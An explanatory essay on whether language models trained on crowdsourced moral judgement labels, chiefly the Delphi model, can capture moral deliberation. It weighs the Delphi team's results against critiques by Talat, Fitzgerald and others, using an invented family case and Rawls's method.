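# Can models trained on moral judgement labels capture moral deliberation?

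## What moral judgement models predict, and what moral deliberation is

A moral judgement model is a computer program that takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral verdict on it. Delphi, the best-known of these models, returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Its developers gathered a very large number of descriptions, each paired with a judgement, or label, that a person had recorded. They then trained a language model to produce the label from the description, rather than writing rules about friends or fake news. The people who record the labels, called annotators, are usually crowdworkers whom researchers pay per task through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

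Moral deliberation is the process by which people reach and revise moral verdicts. They weigh considerations, argue over them and change their views, which can take an afternoon or generations. Whether a model trained on moral judgement labels can capture any of this depends partly on what it is trained to do and partly on what "capture" means.

Most of the datasets date from 2020 (the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Social-Chem-101, Moral Stories) and 2021 (ETHICS, Scruples), and all of them took at least some of their text from the discussion site Reddit. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put Delphi online for anyone to question. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described the system. Visitors soon drew offensive answers from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer, according to Carnegie Council's *Money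 Can't Buy You Morality*. In November *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) criticised Delphi. The following July *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), published at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, extended the critique to the whole task. The Delphi team's journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* more than three years after the launch and reported a 92.8% match to annotators' labels on unseen examples.

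### From labelled pairs to a model

Talat and colleagues give the training set-up in its barest form. The data are N pairs (sₙ, jₙ), where sₙ is the text describing a situation and jₙ is the judgement an annotator wrote in response. For any description s, the model assigns a probability p(j | s) to each possible judgement j. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, over many small steps, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

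−Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for training a language model to produce a given text. In the first version of their paper, Talat and colleagues noted that they had to assume Delphi was trained with this loss, because its developers had not yet released details of the training procedure.

For each pair, the sum depends only on the probability the model assigned to the judgement the annotator wrote. A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and one close to 0 adds a great deal. The sum has no term for why the annotator chose that judgement, how long she hesitated, or whether she would choose it again.

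Suppose ten annotators judge the same description, and seven write "it's okay" while three write "it's wrong". A model that gives "it's okay" a probability of 99% and "it's wrong" 1% has a loss of about 13.9 on these ten pairs (with natural logarithms), nearly all of it from the three "it's wrong" labels. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 6.9. A model that assigns 70% and 30%, matching the annotators' split, has the lowest possible loss, 6.1.

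In general, if a share q(j) of annotators gives judgement j and the model assigns it probability p(j), the average loss is −Σ q(j) log p(j), which is lowest exactly when p(j) = q(j) for every j. A model therefore minimises the loss by matching how often annotators give each judgement, whether those judgements are wise or foolish.

A model's predictions depend heavily on how developers process the labels before training. Many datasets use aggregation, which turns several annotators' labels into one, usually by majority vote. A majority vote on the ten labels above discards the three dissenting labels and leaves a single "it's okay", so the model with the lowest loss is now the one that gives "it's okay" a probability of 100%.

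Developers also want the model to handle descriptions that weren't in its training data, so they hold some pairs back from training and check its output against their labels. A Delphi label usually has two parts. The first is a class, which is positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual), and the second is a short phrase such as "it's rude" or "you shouldn't". Jiang and colleagues scored the classes automatically. To score the phrases, they took 1,000 examples, asked three crowdworkers per example whether the model's phrase was a plausible judgement, and used the majority answer. One of their scores merges "positive" with "discretionary" because, they say, the line between them is often unclear. That is reasonable for their own example, eating apples, but for a harder choice it hides the difference between two pieces of moral advice, "you ought to do this" and "this is up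 to you".

The phrases cover more than morality in the narrow sense. Delphi returns "it's dangerous" for throwing a metal ball and "it's bad" for drinking soy milk when allergic to soy. Talat and colleagues object that the soy milk case requires no moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included manners and conventions, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral and merely social norms. Both points seem fair, so a high score on such data measures a grasp of everyday social acceptability, of which moral judgement is one part.

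Talat and colleagues argue that, at best, the probabilities from a model trained on moral judgement labels would resemble the results of a poll of the population that supplied the labels, taken at the time it supplied them. Delphi's population had little diversity. Jiang and colleagues describe it as mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They also describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of US participants, so the two sides nearly agree on the narrow question of what the model estimates.

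### Describing morality and making moral claims

A model's output can be a descriptive or a normative claim. A descriptive claim reports what some people think is right, such as "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong". A normative claim states what is right or what to do, such as "this is wrong". In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) describe this as a distinction between branches of ethics. Descriptive ethics studies the values and norms people hold empirically, for example through surveys, without judging them. Normative ethics investigates which norms are justified, and anyone who evaluates an action as right or wrong is already doing normative ethics.

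Labels can directly support descriptive claims. A researcher who wants to know how often a group condemns an act can count the group's labels, and can check a model's estimate against a new count. Held-out testing also compares a model's output with labels, and it cannot settle a normative question because those labels are its only standard of correctness. If every annotator shared a prejudice, a model that reproduced it would get a perfect score.

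A moral judgement model's output usually has the form of a normative claim, such as "it's wrong", rather than a prediction that most annotators would write "it's wrong". Jiang and colleagues say they release Delphi's judgements without necessarily endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply in effect that judging a situation is normative whatever the intention. This confusion is not limited to Delphi. Vida and colleagues surveyed 92 papers on morality in language processing and found that 61 did not define the moral terms they used. They list eleven publications, including Delphi's, that claim a basis in descriptive or applied ethics while their models pass judgement on new situations.

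A verdict is also distinct from the reasons for it. Two annotators may both write "it's okay" about breaking a promise to a dying relative, one because the dead cannot be harmed and the other because the promise was extracted under pressure. They disagree about nearly everything that matters in the case, but a model trained on their verdicts receives two identical examples.

### One decision, three levels of deliberation

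The following case is invented. Helen's father, whose memory is failing, lives with her. In January a friend mentions care homes. Helen thinks moving him would be wrong because she promised him, in the week her mother died, that he would stay at home. In March he leaves a pan burning on the stove while she is at work, and she starts to wonder whether the promise covered a situation that neither of them had foreseen. By April she is worn out and ready to sign the forms. Then she visits the home at lunchtime, dislikes how the staff talk as if the residents weren't there, and decides against it. In June she moves him to a smaller home ten minutes away. By then she has come to think that she owed him her attention more than a particular bedroom, and that she had been giving him less and less of it.

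This is intrapersonal deliberation, or deliberation within one person. Her verdict changes three times. Some changes follow new facts (the stove, the lunchtime visit), but the last also follows a new understanding of an old fact, the promise. She favours a care home in April because she wants relief, and favours it again in June for different reasons.

Her brother and sister take part too. Paul, who lives abroad, calls the move a betrayal. Anna answers that he may use that word once he has sat up with their father every night for a week. They are now arguing about fairness among the three of them as well as about their father. The argument leads Paul to offer to pay for a night carer, which they try for a month without success. Their father says he does not want to be a burden, and the next day asks why anyone is talking about moving. In June the family settles on a plan that none of them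 had in mind in January. At this communal level, people give one another reasons, answer them, make offers, and sometimes change the options they were arguing about.

Meanwhile, all four of them are using ideas they inherited. Paul appeals to filial duty, the idea that children owe care to their ageing parents, and reminds his sisters that their grandmother died in her daughter's front room. Anna asks why these stories always take place in a daughter's front room. Helen distinguishes a duty to see that a parent is well looked after from a duty to provide the care oneself. They are disputing what filial duty requires and of whom. Helen's children overhear much of this and will start from a slightly different version of the idea. Over decades, such arguments in many families can change what a whole culture expects of people with ageing parents, and this slow revision is the cultural level.

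Talat and colleagues are referring to the communal and cultural levels when they describe ethics as something people continuously form through debate and dissent from accepted norms. Their opponents, Jiang and colleagues, agree that morality is "neither monolithic nor static" and conclude that AI systems should be sensitive to differences between societies and to change over time. The open question is how much of that change a model of recorded verdicts can capture.

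### What one label would record

Suppose the phrase "moving my father into a care home" appears in a dataset. An annotator who has never met Helen reads it, perhaps for a few seconds, and records a class, such as "discretionary", and a phrase, such as "it's okay". This accurately records one person's response to that wording on that day, but it leaves out the promise, the stove, Paul's money and Anna's question about daughters.

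Now suppose Helen is the annotator. She labels the move "it's wrong" in January and "it's okay" in June. A model trained on both labels minimizes cross-entropy loss by giving each 50%. Unless the dataset records who gave each label and when, her change of mind can't be distinguished from a lasting disagreement between two people. If Helen, Paul and Anna each supply one label in June, a majority vote yields "it's okay" and discards Paul's dissenting label.

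A defender of labels can fairly answer that the description leaves out too much, and that developers can add to it. Jiang and colleagues did so for many situations. Delphi returns "it's rude" for ignoring a phone call from a friend, and a milder verdict if the description adds that the two have just had a fight. A researcher could add the promise and the burning pan to the description of Helen's case, and the labels would very likely change. This improves the prediction, but the added facts are part of the input s, and the model still learns to produce a class and a phrase. Someone also has to decide which facts to include, and working out which facts mattered was a large part of what Helen did between January and June.

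### Four senses of "capture"

People who disagree about whether models can capture moral deliberation often mean different things by "capture." Four of these meanings need to be kept separate, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| What the model would do | In Helen's case | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the verdict | Return "it's okay" if that is what most people would answer | Agreement with held-out labels |
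| Predict the spread of verdicts | Estimate what share of people would answer "it's okay", "it's wrong" or "it's up to you" | Agreement with the shares in a new poll of the same population, without aggregation |
| Reproduce the reasoning and revision | Produce the considerations that moved her, and change its verdict where she changed hers | Comparison with people's reasons and changes of mind over time, and a check that the stated reasons really drive the output |
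| Take part in deliberation | Offer Anna or Paul a reason, meet an objection, give way to a better argument | The effect on the people in the discussion, and whether they can challenge the model and hold someone answerable for it |

If developers keep each annotator's label separate, cross-entropy training trains a model to predict the distribution of verdicts, and the most probable one serves as the single verdict. Training on aggregated labels only trains the model to predict the majority verdict.

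This training does not target reasoning or revision. A model might still learn something like them, because the easiest way to predict verdicts on thousands of unfamiliar situations might be to represent the considerations that people weigh. High accuracy on new situations would be only weak evidence of this, since a model can also predict the right label from associations between words that have little to do with anyone's reasons.

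Taking part in deliberation is further still from predicting labels, and it does not require good prediction. Anna contributed to her family's decision by asking an awkward question, and she did not need to guess what most people would answer. Someone who argues against a prevailing norm will score badly as a predictor of the majority's verdicts while the norm lasts, but their argument may still change those verdicts. Talat and colleagues hold that debate requires agency, which they think language models lack. Others would require only that a model's contributions be open to challenge and useful to the people deliberating. On either view, agreement with held-out labels, however high, does not test whether a model captures deliberation in this sense.

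## The case for learning morality from labelled judgements

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by collecting moral verdicts instead of writing down principles for a program to apply. They call their method "bottom-up" and the use of principles "top-down", and their examples of top-down principles are the Ten Commandments, the Hippocratic Oath and the European Union's AI Act. They defend their choice with two arguments, one about how rules fail and one about whose values end up in the system. They also think the work is urgent because of what other AI systems already do.

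### Why examples rather than rules

"Lying to protect my loved one's feelings" breaks the rule against lying in order to keep the rule against hurting people you love. Someone who knows the situation can often tell which rule matters more. A program that has only the two rules needs a further rule to rank them, then exceptions to the ranking, and so on for every pair of rules that can conflict. Jiang and colleagues compare this with the early decades of AI, when researchers tried to write intelligence down in logical form and produced programs that failed on varied real inputs. They expect programs that learn from many examples to do far better in ethics, as such programs have elsewhere in AI.

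The comparison works well for brittleness but less well for correctness, because moral labels have no independent check equivalent to a biopsy, which can show that a doctor's label for a tumour was wrong.

Researchers who write moral rules must also use their own moral judgement from the start, because they have to choose which principles to consider. Jiang and colleagues argue that a large collection of many people's views on simple, familiar situations reduces this need. They concede that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they made some value-laden choices themselves. For instance, they chose the source datasets and included one specifically to counter social prejudice. Each of these choices can affect Delphi's answers, but they are smaller than a choice between Kant and utilitarianism, so this approach still relies less on the researchers' own moral judgement than writing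 rules does.

In a Carnegie Council article on Delphi, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan objected that the research paper released with the demo dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic". They also pointed out that the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" come from two decades of scholarship on machine morality, which includes arguments that neither approach is enough alone. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues agreed that machine morality needs both.

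In their earlier preprint, Jiang and colleagues make an argument from urgency based on AI systems other than Delphi. They observe that AI already screens job applications and steers cars, and that these tasks involve moral decisions whether or not anyone designed the system to make them. Regulation and human supervision help, but Jiang and colleagues think that the speed, scale and complexity of modern systems leave gaps. On this view, refusing to build models of moral judgement leaves machines to make moral decisions without any representation of morality.

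A model trained on moral judgements can be used as a component of a larger system rather than as a moral authority, and Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi in that role. After further training on 100 examples from each of two hate-speech datasets, it beat the best comparison model by 4.05% on one and 5.81% on the other. They also used it to choose among candidate sentences while another model wrote short stories. Human raters scored the resulting stories between 12.1% and 30.5% higher on prosocial measures than those from the strongest alternatives, with no loss in writing quality. Neither task requires deliberation. A filter only has to sort sentences better than the available alternatives, so good predictions of people's verdicts may be enough.

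### What went into Delphi

Jiang and colleagues named their training data the Commonsense Norm Bank. It contains 1.7 million judgements from four main sources:

- Social Chemistry, about everyday situations, supplied about 1.5 million.
- Moral Stories, which pairs moral and immoral actions in short narratives, supplied 144,000.
- Social Bias Frames, a collection of online posts with labels for offensive implications, supplied 28,000.
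- ETHICS, from which the team took short and morally unambiguous scenarios, supplied 21,000.

The 1.7 million training items come from far fewer separate judgements. Social Chemistry has nearly 300,000 "rules of thumb", short statements written by annotators, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Jiang and colleagues used templates and semi-automatic rewriting to get several training items from one statement. They paired the original with the answer "yes, it is kind", and its reverse, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind". They also turned statements into questions, attached background details to actions, and varied punctuation and capital letters to help the model cope with untidy input. For the three smaller sources, they derived phrases such as "it's bad" from a binary class label, so an annotator did not always choose those words.

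Repeating a judgement in different wording is ordinary practice in machine learning, and it makes a model more robust. But it gives reason to doubt that 1.7 million examples represent 1.7 million people, or even 1.7 million occasions on which someone considered a case, because a single annotator's view of kindness can appear in the data many times.

The model began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable parameters. Researchers had already trained a version of it, called UNICORN, to answer questions that need common sense. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on plain facts. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to tell a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that live sockets can give a shock. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank, which took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips.

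Delphi has two modes. The yes/no mode takes a claim and returns agreement or disagreement, along with a short phrase. For "women cannot be scientists", the phrase is "no, women can". About 478,000 training items have this form. The free-form mode takes a situation, or a question about one, and returns the class and phrase described earlier. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license", the phrase is "it is irresponsible". For the question "can you drive your friend to the airport in the morning?", it is "it is considerate".

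### How well the predictions hold up

Delphi scored 92.8% on held-out items. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with examples in its prompt. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training, even with efforts to align a model with human values, does not fully teach it to predict moral judgements.

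Delphi did outscore GPT-4 by 13 points, but the comparison was uneven. Delphi had trained on a very large number of items with the same style and short answer phrases as the test, while GPT-4's prompt included no examples. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from at most thirty examples, which suggests that a good part of Delphi's lead came from learning what sort of answer the test required. All these models are also several generations old, so the comparison reflects the state of the art in 2023 and cannot settle whether today's general models need a "moral textbook".

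In another of the team's experiments, Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than two thousand. Training on the full set, about a thousand times as many, raised the figure to 93.2%. Most of the performance therefore came from the pretrained model and a small sample of judgements. Bottom-up learning from the Norm Bank seems to have refined an ability to judge social acceptability that T5 and UNICORN had largely learned from other text.

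Held-out items resemble the training data, so Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations in which added context affects the moral judgement. Context can change Delphi's output: it returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, for instance, but "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On the 259 situations, Delphi was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3. Whenever context made people's verdicts more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. It matched people on both the direction and the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

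This result comes closest to Helen's changes of mind. A model that responds to the child in the bear example could plausibly respond to the burning pan in Helen's. But the test compares separate descriptions, each of which already includes the relevant fact. It doesn't cover what happened in June, when Helen came to see the same promise differently. The developers also wrote the test themselves, and 259 items is a small number for a claim about all everyday situations.

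A third test checked Delphi for prejudice. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. It made none for gender or sexual orientation. Its error rate was highest for socioeconomic status, at 6.07%, with poor and homeless people among the groups affected. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%.

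Jiang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Delphi has learned people's aspirations against prejudice. Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. A model might reject "Homeless people have the right to own property" because the sentence can read as a description of how the world treats homeless people. Either way, to find out whether the labels had taught Delphi a prejudice, the researchers had to score its answers against the Universal Declaration instead of the annotators' labels.

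A model with a low average error rate can also make embarrassing mistakes. According to Carnegie Council, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and disapproved only at $15 billion. Its first version condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. The developers had corrected the potato verdict by version 1.0.4, but the mistake is consistent with a model that had linked the word "violently" to condemnation regardless of what was being treated violently.

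### What happens when a few words change

A contrast set checks for such shortcuts. The tester takes an item that a model handles well and changes it as little as possible, ideally so that the right answer changes too. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) applies this method to Moral Stories, one of the Norm Bank's four sources. The dataset's creators had reported 99.8% accuracy for a classifier that sorted its actions into moral and immoral. Fitzgerald's copy of that classifier scored 99.55% on the original 2,000 test items.

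He then edited the first 333 stories in several ways. In one story, a girl gives her classmates cigarettes, which he changed to candy cigarettes. In another, a husband encourages his wife to exercise after she has gained an unhealthy amount of weight, and the edit changed "gaining" to "losing". On the 188 stories where his edits reversed the correct label, accuracy fell to 51.58%. Among the larger groups of edits, accuracy was lowest when he changed an object, such as the cigarettes, with 6 right out of 23.

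The edits reversed the correct answers, so a classifier that kept its original verdicts would have scored close to zero. This one scored 51.58%, changing its verdict in about half of the cases where it should have. Guessing between the two labels would give a similar score, but the result can also mean something slightly better, because the classifier did respond to many of the edits. Its 99.55% on the original items gave no indication that it would miss so many others.

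Rewording a description without changing the events also changed the classifier's verdicts. When Fitzgerald inserted judgements into the descriptions, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", accuracy fell to 77.09% on 227 items. Subtler slanting, such as saying that a man held out his hand "threateningly" to a cat, reduced it to 59.41% on 101 items, though some of those edits arguably change the facts as well as the tone. The classifier got every item right when Fitzgerald swapped characters' names and genders.

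These results come from 333 stories, and one author, Fitzgerald, both wrote the edits and chose the new labels. Some of his labels are disputable. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and relabelled the call as moral. A rusty nail is a reason to see a doctor about tetanus, but plenty of people would still say that George should not have called an ambulance, and the edited story keeps the detail that the crew were annoyed. A classifier that still labelled the call immoral would be marked wrong on this item, even though it might well agree with most readers.

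The classifier was also a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, not Delphi, and it had not trained on the whole Norm Bank. Delphi might have done better, given its perfect score for direction on the 259 situations. But its developers wrote those situations to see whether it could follow context, whereas Fitzgerald wrote his to find where a classifier would fail, which usually turns up more failures. His experiment shows that a classifier can score above 99% on held-out items and still miss the detail that decides a verdict. Delphi's 92.8% warrants the same caution until someone runs a comparable test on Delphi.

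Despite these objections, Fitzgerald sees a possible use for ethics models. He calls any such classifier a "screenshot" of a few dozen annotators' minds at the moment of labelling, and thinks it unwise to hand human moral decisions over to one. But he suggests that such a classifier may be the least imperfect way to translate human values for a general AI system, for example by supplementing the models that score a system's answers during training. This is close to Jiang and colleagues' argument from urgency.

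### Delphi+ and correction by the public

The public demo exposed many of the model's failures. Visitors sent more than four million queries, many of them designed to provoke errors. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of these queries for a second round of training. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. The selected queries ranged from "black people walking towards you at night" to "mass genocide for greater good".

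The researchers showed each query and Delphi's answer to at least three annotators and asked them to correct any answer they thought was wrong. This produced 200,000 more query-answer pairs. They trained an improved model, Delphi+, on these pairs and the Norm Bank. The failure rate on the human-rights prompts fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% with the "should" wording.

One could, with some justification, see this as moral revision through public challenge. Members of the public gave Delphi cases that its developers had not considered, the developers took the failures seriously, and the model's verdicts changed. Many human institutions respond to criticism more slowly. Developers can also repeat the process whenever they like, which answers the objection that a trained model must keep its first verdicts forever.

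The people who issued the challenge had little part in settling it, though. A visitor who typed "black people walking towards you at night" contributed a query. The training data didn't include any anger she felt about the answer, or any explanation she could have given of what was wrong with it. Researchers decided which queries mattered, and paid annotators supplied the new verdicts. Those annotators could see Delphi's answer, which may have drawn some of them towards it. The process behind Delphi+ went from an objection, in the form of an awkward query, to a new round of labelling, without an exchange like the one between Paul and Anna.

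Delphi+ shows that developers can revise a moral judgement model in response to the public. Researchers and annotators decide on the revisions outside the model, and their decisions reach it as more labels. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as still data-driven, though they say that choosing new data to fill particular gaps approximates a top-down measure.

### Adding rules to the verdicts

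The team's other remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, uses moral principles directly. It combines Delphi's verdict on a situation with verdicts on related situations and the output of moral rules, checks them for contradictions, and derives a final answer from the judgements it keeps. In the published example, Delphi alone classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, the class for matters of individual discretion.

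The program first rewords the phrase as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" and "mass genocide in the name of the greater good", and breaks it into the parts "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi then evaluates each of these separately, returning a negative verdict on both rewordings and on "mass genocide", and a positive one on "achieve a greater good".

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. Jiang and colleagues turned ten of his principles, among them "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", into rules a computer can run. A separate common-sense model, COMET, lists the event's likely causes and effects, and the program counts morally significant words in that list to decide which principles apply. In the genocide example, three rules, each in two versions, produce six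 more verdicts, all negative.

The result is a "moral constraint graph" with eleven nodes, each a verdict. The program draws a line between two verdicts if together they violate a logical constraint. For example, two wordings of the same event should receive the same verdict, so a line joins "neutral" for the original phrase to "negative" for a rewording.

The next step is MAX-SAT, short for maximum satisfiability, a standard method for satisfying as many constraints as possible when they cannot all hold together. The program chooses which nodes to keep so as to maximise

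Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps node i and 0 if the program drops it, and wᵢ is the node's weight. The second sum has one term for each contradictory pair, and that term can equal 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two nodes. Delphi's verdicts on the original phrase and its rewordings have weight 3. Its verdicts on the parts have weight 1, as do all the rules.

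Dropping the "neutral" verdict on the original phrase therefore loses 3 points and gains 1 point for each contradiction it removes. If the verdict contradicts both rewordings and both versions of "do not kill", dropping it gains 4 points and loses 3, so the program drops it. If it contradicted only the two rewordings, dropping it would gain only 2 points, so the program would keep it despite the inconsistency. The program then takes a majority vote among the nodes it has kept, which gives a negative answer for genocide.

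In this example the vote would have given the same answer, since nine of the eleven verdicts were negative from the start. The graph is still useful because it lets a developer see that Delphi answered one wording of a question incorrectly and two others correctly. The error is easier to trace there than in 11 billion parameters.

The method favours verdicts that agree with each other, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. If Delphi's verdicts showed the same prejudice however a case was worded, and no rule covered the case, the graph would be consistent and the final answer would be prejudiced. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries from the demo, measured against the majority vote of five annotators per query, but 2.0% less accurate on Norm Bank items.

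### How far Rawls supports the method

Jiang and colleagues claim the moral philosopher John Rawls as a precursor of this approach. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable procedure, at least for some cases, for deciding between competing interests. According to Jiang and colleagues, he imagined presenting many moral scenarios to various people and analysing their judgements for common patterns, but lacked the technology to do it, which crowdsourcing and neural networks now provide.

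Rawls was more particular about whose judgements to use than this account suggests. He wanted those of "competent judges", and in his later work he relied on "considered judgements", meaning those that people make under conditions that favour good judgement. His conditions look like this beside the Norm Bank:

| Rawls's condition | Labels in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| The judge has normal intelligence; brilliance is unnecessary | Crowdworkers presumably qualify |
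| The judge knows how the world works and what common actions usually lead to | Probably met for everyday situations |
| The judge knows the particular facts of the case | The annotator has only the description, often a few words long |
| The judge is reasonable and has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests involved | The Norm Bank does not record this |
| The judge is calm and confident, has no direct stake, and wants to reach the correct decision | Annotators rarely have a stake in the case; the Norm Bank does not record the rest |

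Two of these conditions help Jiang and colleagues. Rawls thought that ordinary intelligent people have moral insight, so he would have had no objection to crowdworkers as such, and annotators who have never met Helen's father have no personal interest in where he lives. The condition that they know the case is much harder to meet. By this standard, an annotator who labels Helen's case from a single phrase does not yet know enough to judge it.

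The restriction to competent judges also helps defend Rawls against Peter Singer's charge of relativism. Singer argued that different sets of judgements could support different moral theories. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replied that Rawls counts only judgements on which competent judges agree. This defence does not work for a dataset that includes people's verdicts without checking their competence and sometimes settles their differences by majority vote. Even with the restriction, philosophers disagree about how much the procedure can justify. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues that the procedure's results were more doctrinaire from the beginning than the method should have allowed.

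Rawls's method and Delphi's training also differ in what they produce. Rawls was looking for principles that people could state, examine and use to settle conflicts. Delphi's training finds patterns in people's judgements and stores them as numbers. Delphi can use these numbers to make the kind of predictions that a good set of principles would make, but nobody can read them as principles, let alone accept or reject them.

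Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls moved beyond collecting judgements. By the time of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that ethics must "work from both ends". We sometimes change a principle because a firm judgement about a case shows that it is wrong, and sometimes keep the principle and give up the judgement, even a popular one. Reflective equilibrium is the state we reach when our judgements and principles fit together after such adjustments, and further reflection can always disturb it.

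Delphi-Hybrid has both judgements and principles, so it resembles this more than Delphi does. The program can overrule a judgement, but although it may drop a rule from the calculation for one case, the rule returns unchanged for the next, however many verdicts have gone against it. By contrast, in June Helen revised her idea of what her promise required, rather than discarding the promise as inconsistent, and the revised idea would apply to later decisions about her father too.

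The balance between the principles and Delphi's predictions has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of 3 and 1 because they worked best on their development data, so agreement with annotators' labels determined how much the principles counted relative to Delphi's predictions of such labels. They present Gert's rules as a demonstration, without endorsing them, and note that developers could substitute others. A person or a community could therefore revise the rules after seeing what they imply, but they would then be doing the part of reflective equilibrium that the program leaves out.

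Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium" and offer it as a foundation for future work that might do so. Such work would need a way for a verdict to change a principle, which no term in the hybrid's formula provides.

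## The case that ethics is a process labels cannot replace

Jiang and colleagues treat the missing half of reflective equilibrium as a task for future work. Talat and colleagues think that no such addition would make a moral judgement model fit to decide moral questions, because the task itself is mistaken. In their view, even a model that predicted labels perfectly would amount to a poll of its annotators at one moment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on moral argument by language models, cites Talat and colleagues among critics who call this kind of label prediction a category error, treating one kind of thing as if it were another.

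### What averaging can find

In a well-known contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average of all the guesses came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues use the case to show what crowds are good at. Each guess can be written as gᵢ = w + eᵢ, where w is the ox's weight and eᵢ is that person's error. The average of n guesses is then

w + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

If some people guess too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel and the average is close to the ox's true weight, w. Anyone can check the result by weighing the ox.

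According to Talat and colleagues, a moral question has no single answer that someone could verify, so the average of many moral judgements is only an average opinion. They also point out that anti-Roma views are common in much of Europe, and that in some areas most people hold them. This raises a separate problem, which would remain even if moral questions had verifiable answers. When annotators share a prejudice, their errors do not cancel out, and adding more annotators only gives a more precise estimate of the prejudice.

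A moral realist can reject the contrast with the ox. Realists hold that moral claims report facts and are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view moral questions have right answers even though we lack a scale to check them, just as the ox would have a weight even if the fair had no scale. Shared prejudice is a harder problem for the realist, because she needs a way to find out which errors people share without counting verdicts. Talat and colleagues also rely on a standard other than majority opinion when they call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where the majority favours it. That doesn't commit them to realism, but it does mean they can't equate moral correctness with what most people think.

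The missing scale is also a practical problem for developers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, works very well in fields like mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* notes that moral reasoning has no such rule-based check.

For p(j | s) to model moral judgement well, the descriptions in the data must also represent the situations that call for moral judgement. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what a representative sample of those situations would look like. And people may judge a situation differently from a description of it. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Francis and colleagues in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text. Better sampling and fuller descriptions would reduce both problems, so these objections apply more to existing datasets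 than to training models on moral judgement labels in general.

### Describing opinion and issuing verdicts

Talat and colleagues argue that issuing a verdict is always normative, and this leads them to question the diversity that Jiang and colleagues count as a strength of their data. Someone describing a population's morals expects its members to disagree, but a person deciding what to do cannot act on "it's wrong" and "it's okay" at once. So if developers want one normative view from their data, Talat and colleagues say, praising its diversity amounts to saying that the ideal ethical model should contradict itself.

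This argument goes too far, because a single moral outlook can include the view that some choices are up to the individual, and disagreement among annotators may be good evidence that a choice is one of those. A model can also report that annotators split 70–30 without contradicting itself. The argument does succeed against a model that learns from conflicting labels and then returns one of them as the verdict without reporting the conflict.

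The best reply to the charge of normativity is that it applies to a use of the model rather than the model itself. The same probabilities could appear on screen as "about 70% of this group of American crowdworkers would call this okay", which is a descriptive claim. Talat and colleagues nearly agree, allowing that a corpus of moral judgements might serve as a tool for descriptive ethics if its makers justify it as any social scientist would, by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. They add that descriptive models do not need a "moral textbook" or make decisions, whereas the Delphi team's account of its aims includes both a moral textbook and making decisions.

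Changing the wording would remove the confusion for a careful reader, but it might do less for someone who wants to know what to do and treats the percentage as an answer. How far people defer to a model in this way is an empirical question, and the logical point about normativity can't show the answer.

### Dissent and the right to object

Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that one age's universal belief can become to the next "so palpable an absurdity" that people struggle to imagine how anyone held it. They give slavery and homophobia as examples of things that societies once defended and many people now condemn, and infer that disagreement is essential to how a society forms its ethical views. If so, people need to know which norms are in force and be able to object to them. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgement model offers neither. They call this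 "populism without democracy", because the model implicitly appeals to the majority while giving nobody a chance to take part.

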